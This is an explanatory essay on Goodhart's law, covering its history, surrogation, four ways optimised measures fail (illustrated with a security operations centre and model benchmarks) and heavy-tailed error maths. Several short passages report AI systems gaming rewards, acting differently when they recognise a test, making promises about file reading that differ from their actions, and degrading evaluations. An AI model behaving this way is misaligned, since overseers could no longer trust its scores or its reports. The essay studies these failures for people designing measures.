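# Goodhart's law in practice: what to log, and which measures to use as targets

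## What Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it stands for once people or machines are under pressure to improve the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to school tests, hospital waiting times, sales bonuses and the training of AI systems.

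In a security operations centre (SOC), a team watches an organisation's computer systems and responds to attacks. Software raises alerts, and each alert opens a ticket. An analyst decides whether the ticket describes a real attack or a false positive (an alert for something harmless), then closes it. The manager wants the team to catch attacks but can't count the ones everyone missed, so the manager tracks tickets closed per hour, which the ticketing software already records. At first, this number is informative. If one analyst spends twelve minutes on each ticket and closes five an hour, a colleague who closes two may well be struggling. Then the manager ties a bonus to the number, and the first analyst cuts each ticket to four minutes and closes fifteen an hour. Whether the team catches more attacks depends on what the analyst used to do with the other eight minutes. If the analyst spent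 them checking neighbouring machines for the same intruder, the team may now catch fewer.

Catching attacks is the goal (G), which is what the manager wants and often cannot observe directly. Tickets closed per hour is a measure (M), also called a metric or proxy, which is a recorded quantity that stands in for the goal. A measure becomes a target when a reward, an order or a training process pushes someone or something to improve it. Optimisation pressure is the strength of that push. A bonus of 1% of salary applies light pressure, while the threat of dismissal or a training run that repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score applies heavy pressure.

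If the measure M and the goal G are on the same scale, the error is the difference between them, ε = M − G. Any rise in M is then a rise in G, a rise in ε, or some of both. Careful investigation raises G slowly and takes effort, while closing tickets unread raises ε with almost no effort, so an analyst under pressure will be tempted to close tickets unread. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy under optimisation, and sorts such effects into four kinds by mechanism. In ordinary usage, the term also covers a relationship that weakens or reverses without collapsing.

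### Three wordings

Until 1971 the authorities in Britain capped bank lending, and the big banks ran a cartel that fixed the interest rates they paid and charged. A reform called Competition and Credit Control ended both. Economists at the Bank of England had used data from earlier years to fit equations relating the stock of money to incomes and interest rates. After the reform, the equations for M3, a broad measure of money that includes most bank deposits, failed badly. The banks competed for deposits by raising the rates they paid while keeping loans cheap, and at times in 1972 and 1973 a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. This added to M3 but did almost nothing for the real economy. Over six months of 1973, M3 grew at an annualised rate of almost 30%. M1, a narrower measure that officials gave less weight, stayed close to what the old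 equations predicted.

In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The 1984 text is a reprint of a paper he presented in Sydney in July 1975, which a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies as the first to refer to the law.

In an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He had noticed a pattern across countries. Central banks had each picked the monetary aggregate with the steadiest past relationship to incomes. By 1975 many such relationships were failing, but the failures seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had picked. The oil shock and the property boom could explain a general decline, and picking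 the best-looking record out of several could explain some disappointment, but neither explains why the chosen aggregate should end up doing worse than the ones the banks passed over.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives a plainer example. Sales of wedding rings predict weddings, and weddings predict births, though less reliably than they once did. But a government that tried to slow population growth by restricting ring sales would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation between ring sales and births is not accidental, but it depends on arrangements that the policy would change.

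Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, formulated Campbell's law with schools and social programmes in mind. The law is that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was the achievement test, whose scores can be a good sign of what pupils know under normal teaching. When scores become the goal of teaching, they stop being a good sign and the teaching gets worse.

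The wording that most people quote comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar who had put the idea in nearly the same words a year earlier. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree, the "2.1". The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it helps to tell students apart.

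People use the three wordings interchangeably, but they describe different events. Goodhart's is about a statistical relation breaking down, which can happen without dishonesty. The British companies that swelled M3 wanted an easy profit and probably did not care what M3 was. Campbell's is about damage to the activity itself. Strathern's is about a measure losing its use, which can happen even when things go well. If every student learns enough for a 2.1, the grade no longer distinguishes between them, even though the teaching has succeeded. In the SOC, Goodhart's version would mean that last year's correlation between closures and caught attacks no longer holds, Campbell's that analysts have stopped investigating, and Strathern's that the manager can no longer tell a good analyst from a bad one. A short note, *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, repeats the researcher Cat Hicks's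 remark that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. That seems right for ticket counts, where abandoned investigations do more harm than a useless number on a dashboard.

Going by the dates, Campbell has the better claim to the law, by about a year, though who came first is disputed. The research note *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions* dates Campbell's talks on the subject to May and October 1974, with forerunners from around 1969, and Goodhart's version to July 1975. Jeff Rodamar investigated the question in 2018 and concluded that Campbell was first. Manheim and Garrabrant said only that he "arguably" was, but Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, later put Campbell first without the hedge. The underlying idea is older. *The Organization Blind to Itself* points to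 V. F. Ridgway, who catalogued the harmful consequences of performance measurement in 1956.

### Treating the measure as the goal

Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for the habit of losing sight of a goal and acting as though the measure were the goal. For example, a manager who wants to improve customer satisfaction might look at survey scores every week for a year and come to believe that the score is customer satisfaction. This can happen without anyone cheating.

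Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation* (2012), which reported experiments on how people in a manager's position use measures of a strategy. The participants tended to pick whatever maximised the measure, even where this worked against the strategy. Tying their pay to the measure strengthened this habit. The habit persisted after the researchers removed the incentive, and even after they changed it so that maximising the old measure meant giving up earnings, which suggests that the participants were not just following the money. Paying people on several measures of the strategy instead of one reduced the extra surrogation that came with pay. In a second study, in 2013, the same researchers found that managers who helped to select the strategy surrogated less. Merely taking part in the discussion did not seem to have the same effect.

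Their explanation is that people replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. This requires a goal that is hard to assess, a readily available measure, and a person who doesn't consciously reject the substitution. For example, a team might answer "How many tickets did we close today?" instead of "Are we catching attacks?" because the ticket count is displayed on the wall.

In a later experiment, Paul Black, Tayler and two colleagues (2021) found surrogation when managers merely saw a measure, with no pay attached, and even when the researchers told them that it mattered no more than the others. This is more worrying for anyone who designs dashboards. Letting people explain their decisions in words may be an inexpensive remedy. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that it reduced both the distorted decisions and the surrogation. None of these experiments took place in a SOC, so the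 size of the effect there is unknown.

Surrogation and corruption can reinforce each other. The American bank Wells Fargo measured long-term customer relationships by cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, and pressed employees hard to raise the number. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without customers' consent. The fraud is an example of Campbell's law. According to Tayler and Michael Harris (2019), management had made the earlier mistake of letting the cross-selling number take the place of the relationships.

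### Keeping, watching and targeting

An organisation can do three things with a quantity it records. It can keep the quantity in its logs (a system's stored event records) and look at it only when someone has a question. It can watch the quantity on a dashboard or through an alert that goes off when the value leaves its usual range. Or it can make the quantity a target.

People have very little reason to distort a number that is only recorded. An analyst who closed a ticket at 02:14 gains nothing from a recorded time of 02:10, so the record is probably accurate. After a breach, an investigator can use it to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the software wrote it. The main exception in security is the intruder, who has good reason to delete or fake the record.

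Watching a number puts mild pressure on people to keep it inside its normal range, because an alert takes up someone's time and may embarrass someone else. Black and colleagues' result suggests that the display alone will also draw people's attention to the number. The pressure stays bearable because an alert leads someone to investigate, and they may well find that the number moved for a good reason or was wrong.

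An argument in Dan Davies's *goodhart as epistemologist* threatens this distinction. Davies used to ask people who favoured affirmative action but opposed quotas how they could claim to care if they never measured admissions, or measured them and did nothing, and how acting on unsatisfactory values differed from having a quota. He admits he was partly trying to be annoying, but the last question is a good one. The best answer is probably that people respond to an alert by investigating and acting on what they find, whereas they judge a target by the number alone. A manager can turn an alert into a target by accident. If the manager scolds the team every time an alert fires, the team has a target of zero alerts, and the quickest way to meet it is to raise the threshold.

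When a number becomes a target, everyone whose pay or standing depends on it, including whoever set the target, has a constant reason to push it in one direction. Goodhart observed that authorities often want to show that they have met their targets, and may hold back when they notice manipulation so that they can claim a success. The people who should be checking the number then have a reason not to. Muller, in *The Tyranny of Metrics*, argues that rewards tend to skew a measure, but that people who agree with the goals behind the rewards are more likely to respond in ways that make the measure more valid. An analyst who takes pride in the work may keep reading tickets properly, with or without a bonus. Machine-learning systems lack this protection. Thomas and Uminsky point out that training a deep-learning model means finding the parameters that reduce a cost function, so the measure is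 the target by definition, and training does not account for anything the cost function leaves out.

The three uses therefore have different requirements. A number kept as a record only has to be accurate. A number used for watching has to look unusual often enough when something is wrong. A target has to keep tracking the goal while people are actively trying to move the number, which is a much stronger requirement, and being easy to record doesn't help a number meet it. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study in which researchers looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, received the tests and ended up with a billing code, rather than who had suffered a stroke, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care.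 Those billing codes are easy to collect and well worth keeping. But if a hospital paid its doctors to reduce the number of stroke codes, they could do it by ordering fewer scans.

A measure can even be a worse target because it is easy to record. A ticket closure is easy to log because the person being assessed does it with a single click, but that also makes it easy to close a ticket without doing the work.

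### What does not follow

Goodhart's 1975 sentence is false if read literally. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and the correlation held after governments promoted hand-washing through laws and school lessons. Washing removes germs whatever the person's reason for doing it, whereas buying a wedding ring, as in Steele's example, does not produce a child.

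Some targets have held up under considerable pressure. Davies points out that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, which remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections is a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is winning. Central banks have mostly given up on intermediate quantities like M3 and now target inflation itself, which has its own problems, though not the ones Goodhart ran into. Davies concludes that a target should be the thing one cares about, not something one believes is related to it.

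That is good advice where it can be followed, but a SOC cannot follow it fully because the attacks it most needs to count are the ones it did not see. Even targets that look direct can depend on reporting. A health officer counts reported infections, and a district that expects punishment for its cases can stop reporting them. Davies grants that targeting the right thing does not guarantee success and that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described.

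Concluding that measuring is useless would be a worse mistake. *The Costs of Accountability* (The American Interest, 2015) opposes the culture of targets but concedes that decisions based on standardised measurement are often better than judgement from personal experience. Davies adds that once a system is too large for one manager to keep track of, someone has to take measurements and write reports. A SOC manager who gives up the ticket count and relies on impressions is still using a proxy. Nobody has written down what shapes those impressions, and analysts can influence them by staying late and sounding confident in meetings.

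## Four ways a measure fails when it is optimised

Anyone who has to use a proxy can still work out how it is likely to fail. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, described four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant defined them more carefully the following year. The distinction matters because a remedy for one mechanism may do nothing about another. For example, averaging six months of figures removes much of the luck from them, but it doesn't help if an analyst closes tickets unread every month.

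The scheme depends on the difference between selecting and intervening. A manager who promotes the analyst with the best figures is selecting, because the figures already exist, while a manager who orders everyone to improve their figures is intervening. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as a cut-off. The regulator, their term for whoever is in charge, picks a threshold c and allows only states of the world in which M is at least c. Selection alone is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures. Causal failure requires someone to intervene, and adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims.

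### Regressional failure

A high score is usually part merit and part luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose an AI company trains 100 variants of a model, runs each one on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and releases the variant that scores best. Each variant's score M is its real ability G plus an error ε, which depends on chance factors such as whether the benchmark included tasks that suited that variant.

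Assume that G and ε are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average variant then has an ability of 0. If a variant scores m, its expected ability and its expected error must add up to m, because M = G + ε:

E[G | M = m] + E[ε | M = m] = m

G and ε have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so the score gives no reason to expect more of one than of the other. The two terms on the left are therefore equal, which gives

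E[G | M = m] = m/2

The variance of M is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the best of the 100 scores is about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 on average. The winner's expected ability is half of that, about 1.77, so a company that takes the score at face value will expect about twice the ability it gets on average.

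Releasing the winner was still the right choice. A variant picked at random has an expected ability of 0, and a company that could see G directly would get 2.51, so choosing by the noisy score achieves about 71% of the possible gain. With 1,000 variants, the expected top score rises to 4.58 and the expected ability to 2.29, so the gap between them widens even as ability improves.

A more accurate measure loses less. If G and ε have mean 0 and variances σ_G² and σ_ε², the formula becomes

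E[G | M = m] = m × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ε²)

Halving the standard deviation of the error, from 1 to 0.5, raises the expected ability from half of the score to four fifths of it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this shortfall the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects, because it affects every inexact measure. These figures assume a bell curve. If very large errors are common enough, selecting only very high scores may gain almost nothing.

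In regressional failure, the winner scores lower on a second, independent test but stays above average. In the example, its expected score on the second test is 1.77. The second test's errors need to be independent of the first's. If the benchmark's answer key contains mistakes that happen to favour one variant, rerunning it will favour that variant again.

These failures can happen without anyone cheating. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists selective reporting among the ways a benchmark loses its link to the ability it was meant to detect. A developer who runs a model twenty times and publishes only the best result will overstate the model's ability, even if every run was conducted honestly.

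### Extremal failure

The data that justified a measure came from a range of ordinary cases. Selecting hard for the measure can lead to cases outside that range, where nobody has checked whether the measure still tracks the goal.

Suppose a SOC manager has looked at a few dozen sets of detection rules, the patterns that software compares with logs or network traffic to raise alerts. In these sets, between 50% and 95% of alerts were false positives, and the sets with lower shares tended to be better at catching attacks. So the manager goes through several hundred more sets and installs the one with the lowest share, which is zero. That set turns out to contain only three rules, which fired twice last year, both times on obvious attacks.

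Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the same relationship holds everywhere, but someone has fitted too simple a formula to a narrow range of data. Suppose the usefulness of a chatbot's answer is G = L − L²/1000, where L is its length in words. An evaluator who has only seen answers of up to 200 words could reasonably fit a straight line worth about 0.8 points per word. At 1,000 words, the line predicts 800 points, but the true value is zero. The line omits the squared term, which was too small to notice in short answers.

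In the other version, a change in regime, the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for, so the link between measured speed and damage changes at that point. A log collector that drops events when overloaded has the same problem. The number of recorded events follows real activity only up to the collector's capacity, so anyone who ranks sites by recorded activity is likely to misjudge the busiest ones.

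Benchmarks can fail this way too. *Why machines will still not rule the world* points out that a fixed benchmark samples a fixed distribution of tasks, and a high score cannot show how a model will do when the tasks change. This is an extremal failure only if pursuing the score led to the unfamiliar cases. If the tasks changed for some other reason, the benchmark is just out of date.

Unlike bad luck, extremal failure can persist when someone measures again. The set of three rules will probably have no false positives next year either, so repeating the measurement would make the manager more confident. One warning sign is that fairly high scores go with good results but the very highest go with strange ones, which people can often notice by reading the top ten cases by hand. Another is that the winning value lies outside the range of the data people used to justify the measure.

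### Causal failure

Two quantities can be correlated without either causing the other, in which case changing one may not change the other. Manheim and Garrabrant draw three causal diagrams, which differ in where the regulator intervenes.

In the diagram for a shared cause, a third factor X has one arrow to the goal and another to the measure:

Goal ← X → Measure

Suppose experience makes analysts better at both catching attacks and passing a certification exam. Exam results will then be a fair guide to who catches attacks. If the manager trains everyone until they are equally experienced, the remaining differences in exam results will reflect only things like nerves and exam technique, so the results will no longer indicate who catches attacks. The team has probably become better at catching attacks, however. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the outcome need not be worse than before, only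 that further optimisation based on the measure may achieve little or do harm.

An intermediary lies on the path from the goal to the measure:

Goal → X → Measure

When analysts stop an attack, they write an incident report, and a dashboard counts the reports. If the manager orders everyone to write exactly two reports a week, the count no longer depends on how many attacks they stopped, so the goal no longer has a causal effect on the measure.

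In the last and simplest diagram, the regulator sets the measure directly and changes nothing else, like a teacher who alters pupils' grades. Training a model on a benchmark's own questions comes close to this. The diagram normally has an arrow from ability to score, and training on the questions adds a second arrow from training directly to the score.

A regulator can also cause this kind of failure even if they understand the system perfectly well at the start. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a builder who uses a model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills. The model may be accurate at first, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind and make the model wrong.

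*The Compliance Gap* (2026) contains an AI example that is harder to label. A model tells its user that it will read each file individually. It may then open the files one at a time or load them all in a single batch, and the text of its answer can be identical either way. Nine human raters could not reliably tell from the text alone which had happened. If training rewards the model based on raters' opinions of the text, it can reinforce the promise without affecting how the model reads files. The paper classes this as regressional, but causal seems the better label, because the training acts on the text and luck has little to do with it. A log of the model's tool calls (its requests to other software, such as a command to open a file) would show how it read the files.

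Being wrong about causes does not by itself produce a causal failure, as Manheim also points out in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*. Someone who has the causes wrong but only selects will get a worse regressional failure or an extremal one. Suppose the manager in the exam example never trains anybody and only hires by exam result. If all the applicants have ten years' experience, the shared cause is the same for everyone, and their exam results barely predict who will catch attacks.

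One can recognise causal failure by comparing high values that arose without intervention with high values that an intervention produced. If teams that wrote many reports before the order were good at stopping attacks, but teams that write many reports because of the order are no better than average, then the order broke the link between writing many reports and being good at stopping attacks. Selecting the teams that already wrote many reports would have found good teams.

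### Adversarial failure

In adversarial cases, someone other than the regulator has an interest in the measure and acts on that interest. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these cases by whether the regulator created the interest.

Sometimes a measure fails because another party has its own aims and knows which measure the regulator will use. In the model from "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law", the regulator's measure is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is whatever else the score picks up. The other party makes high values of X coincide with what it wants. For example, a company might choose its suppliers by their scores on a security questionnaire. The score reflects how secure a supplier is, plus how good it is at filling in questionnaires. A careless supplier that wants the contract can hire someone who is very good at questionnaires. If the company then accepts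 only the top few scores, it may end up with more careless suppliers than it would with a looser cut-off.

In other cases the regulator creates the interest by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story they describe as "supposed". In it, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the scheme left India with more cobras than before.

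A SOC has to deal differently with its own staff and with intruders. An employee games a score mainly because a reward depends on it, so removing the reward should stop most of the gaming. The employee probably also cares to some extent about catching attacks, and the manager can ask why the figures have jumped. An intruder who knows what the SOC logs shares none of its goals, and has no bonus that the manager could remove. The intruder wants the records to look ordinary, so an uneventful dashboard may be a sign of an intrusion.

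When staff game a number, it tends to jump in the month the reward begins and to cluster just above the level that earns the reward, while work that nobody counts gets worse. An intruder may leave the number unchanged, so a mismatch between records that should agree is better evidence of intrusion. For example, a server's log may be empty for an hour in which the network equipment recorded traffic to it.

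An AI model in training is harder to classify. If it scores well because training happened to reward a shortcut, nothing involved has opposing aims, and "causal" describes the failure well enough. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the evaluator's records may look fine because the model recognised the test, which puts the evaluator in a position more like the SOC's with an intruder.

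### One measure under all four headings

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together. The number of detection rules a team writes each month, for example, can fail in all four ways at once.

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has warned SOCs against this measure. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports his concern that it may encourage analysts to write as many rules as possible, which increases false positives and ineffective rules. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* summarises the same warning, describing the result as a proliferation of low-quality rules. Neither article reports data on how often this happens, but it is plausible.

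The first way a measure can fail is through luck. If the manager compares ten rule writers over one month and promotes the one with the highest count, the winner may be whoever was on duty when a software company published a long list of known malicious addresses, each of which is easy to turn into a rule. That person's count will fall back towards the average the next month.

The extremal problem appears when the rule count goes far beyond its old range. Perhaps the manager noticed that the team caught more attacks in months when it wrote ten rules than when it wrote five. That is weak evidence about a month with 200. *How It's Made* (2026), a study of how engineers write rules for network intrusion detection, cites earlier research suggesting that a minority of rules causes the majority of alerts. If that is right, a few careless rules among the 200 could give the analysts so many false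 positives that the team catches fewer attacks than it did with five.

The old correlation probably also had a shared cause. People who understand the network and the likely attackers write more rules and catch more attacks. An order to write more rules doesn't give anyone that understanding, and it may take time away from improving existing rules, which a count of new rules doesn't measure. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) describes people revising rules over time to reduce false positives and refine coverage. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules at a commercial SOC, found that both legacy and recently introduced rules are important for coverage.

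A team could also raise its rule count in an afternoon by importing a bundle of commercial rules. NCC Group's *ruling the rules* reports that the rules its subsidiary Fox-IT wrote in-house had higher precision (the share of alerts that are real) than the commercial sets in the comparison. This is one company's evidence about its own product, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that rules differ in ways a count doesn't measure.

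Finally, a rule writer with a bonus can split one rule into five. An intruder gains from the count's effects without caring about the count itself, because analysts who are busy with false positives have less time for real attacks. An intruder who learns which activity the rules cover also has a reason to avoid that activity, and the monthly count would look just as good.

A manager can find out which of these failures is the main one, because they leave different evidence. If it is luck, the ranking of writers will change from month to month. If it is extreme volume, months with ten new rules will look fine and months with 200 will look bad. If the order to write rules broke the link, rules written to order will catch less than rules people wrote on their own initiative. If it is gaming, many of the rules will be near-copies. *Ruling the Unruly* shows the kind of records this check needs.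 It compared alerts from sensors at two of the SOC's largest customers with reports of actual incidents, and so separated the rules that helped to detect incidents from those that mainly made noise.

### Objections to the four kinds

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique of Garrabrant's scheme, argues that regressional failure is not what Goodhart meant. Its example is choosing basketball players by height. The tallest person available will probably not be the best player, because height and skill are imperfectly correlated. But if taller people are still better on average, height is no worse a guide at the top of the range than lower down. It is still a good measure, and the statistical regularity has not collapsed. The critic would reserve the term "Goodhart" for failures beyond the loss that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable.

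The critic has a good case on the history, because the pattern Goodhart noticed in monetary aggregates was more than bad luck. In the example of the 100 model variants, the winner performs worse than its score suggested, but it is still the variant most likely to be best.

Regressional failure is still a useful category in practice. The critic mentions that a correlation usually weakens within a selected group, and the effect can be large. In the example, the correlation between score and ability is about 0.71 across all variants but about 0.38 among the top tenth by score. The m/2 formula still holds within that group, so the score estimates a variant's ability as well as before, but it is much worse for ranking the selected variants. A manager who checks a hiring test only against the people it selected could easily conclude that someone had been gaming it. Regressional failure is probably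 most useful as a baseline for how much disappointment to expect from luck, so that one looks for another explanation only if the actual disappointment is larger.

The same critic first thought that "adversarial" was too broad to be much use, then accepted the category but wanted to subdivide it. The examples show why. In one, a programmer was training an agent to navigate a room, and an episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Rewards were hard to find and penalties were common, so the agent learned to walk straight out. In another, executives at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose bonuses depended on earnings, inflated the earnings they reported. Only the executives deceived anybody, and putting both cases under one heading hides that important difference.

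*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two cases for AI systems. An agent may shift effort from things the evaluation doesn't cover to things it does, in which case a broader evaluation helps. Or it may work to make its outputs harder to evaluate. A broader evaluation may then be self-defeating, if a capable agent can degrade it faster than people can improve it. The paper offers this as a conjecture.

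Manheim replied to the critic that the 2018 paper had already described adversarial failure as less clear than the others. He added that failures involving several parties are single-party failures that misaligned goals or poor coordination trigger. This also answers a complaint the critic had mostly dropped, that the scheme defines some kinds of failure by statistics and one by the presence of an agent. "Regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how a measure diverges from its goal, while "adversarial" describes who brings the failure about. For example, an employee who splits one rule into five is producing a causal failure on purpose.

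Even with that cleared up, the four kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* applies them to a single proxy, agreement as a sign of good reasoning. People tend to agree with their boss, so a manager who relies on this proxy will seem to reason better after every promotion. The essay's classification of this case changed from adversarial to causal, then to regressional, and finally back to adversarial.

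Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* avoids some of this by classifying the mistake instead of the mechanism. Someone can be wrong about which things cause which, about the shape of the relationship, or about the random variation in it. An appendix fits Garrabrant's four kinds into this scheme, but imperfectly. It explains regressional failure as an intervention that affects the measure by a side route, whereas nobody intervenes in the example of the 100 variants. A separate distinction about timing may be more useful to someone choosing a target. A belief about a measure can be wrong from the start, right at first and later out of date, or right until somebody acts on it. Past data can expose only the first of these mistakes.

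### Questions to ask of a proposed target

One measure can fail in several ways, so it is better to check a proposed target for all of them than to argue about which label fits. Answering the questions below requires no statistics beyond the formula above.

- What exactly is the goal, and how would anyone find out that the measure had gone up while the goal had not?
- How much of a typical high score is luck? If the best performer took a different test of the same thing next month, how far would the score fall?
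- What range of values did people look at when they decided that the measure tracks the goal, and will the target push beyond it?
- Does raising the measure cause the goal to improve? If the two only share a cause, would it be possible to work on the cause instead?
- What is the cheapest way to raise the number, and would it help with the goal at all?
- Who gains if the number goes up, and who gains if it stays normal? Can either of them affect what the system records?
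- What useful work does the measure leave out, and who will still have time to do it?

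## How much pressure a measure can bear

Two measures can track a goal equally well in past data and behave quite differently once a manager uses them as targets. How much pressure a measure can bear depends on how large its largest errors are, whether poor performers tend to have those errors, and what useful work people would drop to improve their scores. Most people check only the correlation between the measure and the goal, which is little help in judging these three things.

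### One faulty record in a thousand

Suppose an AI company scores a very large number of model variants. Their ability, G, follows a standard normal distribution, and their score, M, equals G, except that a recording fault adds 10 to the score of one variant in 1,000. The fault occurs at random, so the affected variants are about as able as the rest. Across all variants, the correlation between score and ability is about 0.95, so most people would consider the score an excellent measure.

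The company keeps every variant that scores above a threshold. The results depend heavily on where it sets that threshold:

| Threshold for M | Share of variants kept | Faulty share of those kept | Mean G of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 97% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.10% | almost 100% | 0.00 |

The faulty variants are a minor problem at a threshold of 2, but at 4 they make up nearly the whole selection, and the company would do almost as well by picking at random. The number of able variants that pass falls very quickly as the threshold rises, while nearly all the faulty ones still pass.

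The best threshold is about 2.44. It keeps roughly one variant in 120, and their mean ability is also 2.44. These match because raising the threshold drops the variants just above it, which increases the mean only while their ability is below the mean. At the best threshold, their ability therefore equals the mean. Nearly all of them are sound, so their ability also equals their score, which is at the threshold.

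If every score has a small, normally distributed error instead of the fault, with the same variance of about 0.1, the correlation is still 0.95. But the mean ability among scores above 4 is 3.86 instead of 0.13.

The company could still use the faulty measure if it discarded implausible scores. Only about one sound variant in a billion scores above 6, whereas nearly every faulty one does. If the company keeps only the variants that score between 4 and 6, their mean ability is about 4.2. This works only because the fault adds so much to the score. If it added 3, faulty variants would get scores that an able variant could have earned.

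### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the end where the extreme values are. In a light tail, such as the bell curve's, values become rare very quickly as they get larger. In a heavy tail they become rare slowly, so an error ten times the usual size is unusual but not astonishing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when the error is independent of the goal, the effect of hard selection depends on how heavy the tails are.

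Suppose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the company sets a threshold m well above 1. The best variant passes only if its error is at least m − 1, and the worst only if its error is at least m. Selection is useful to the extent that the best variant is more likely to pass than the worst.

With bell-curve errors, the best variant's advantage keeps growing as m rises, so harder selection keeps finding better variants.

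With exponential errors, each extra unit of error is rarer by the same factor, so the best variant has the same advantage over the others at every threshold above 1. If the average error is 0.1, the mean ability of the selected variants rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the company becomes more selective, then stays at 0.9 however far it raises the threshold.

With power-law errors, the chance of an error above x is proportional to a negative power of x, such as x^−2.5. With that exponent, the best variant is 5.7 times as likely to pass as the worst when m is 2, but only 1.27 times as likely when m is 11 and 1.03 times when m is 101. As m increases further, ability makes almost no difference to which variants pass, and their mean ability falls back to 0.5, the same as for a random choice.

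A heavy tail in the goal has the opposite effect. If both goal and error follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1 as selection gets stricter, because a very high score is then much more likely to come from real ability than from error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimated how selective one can safely be when the errors have a heavy tail. If ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is about half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With bell-curve errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula suggests that the measure stays informative until one selects about one candidate in 50 billion.

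The heavy-tail figures are a rough warning and can be far too strict. In the recording-fault example, a company following the rule would keep the top 32%, although the best choice was to keep less than 1%. The rule is most useful to someone who knows nothing about the largest errors.

Nobody seems to know how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice. A share between 0% and 100% cannot be wrong by more than 100 points, so it is probably safer than an unlimited total such as bytes transferred or events logged. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback loops produce heavy tails. They simulated a recommender system that changes what its user wants, using a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored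 56,539. They call this result suggestive rather than compelling, which seems fair for such a simple simulation.

### Benign, weak and strong forms

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sorted the possible outcomes by what happens as the threshold rises towards the highest possible score:

- **No Goodhart effect:** measure and goal stay positively correlated among the selected candidates, and the mean goal approaches its maximum.
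- **Benign:** the correlation among the selected candidates falls to zero, but the mean goal still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the mean goal stays below some level short of its maximum, however high the threshold.
- **Strong:** the mean goal falls to its minimum.

Bell-curve errors produce the benign form. The score is nearly useless for ranking very high scorers against one another, but raising the threshold still improves the group. The exponential and power-law errors in the example above produce the weak form.

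The 2024 paper defined "weak" and "strong" differently. It called a Goodhart effect weak if the correlation among top scorers was near zero, and strong if it was negative. When errors follow a power law and the goal is limited, the correlation turns negative while the mean of the goal returns to its ordinary level, so the effect is strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one. The 2025 definitions are more useful for choosing a target, because the level of the goal matters more than the correlation.

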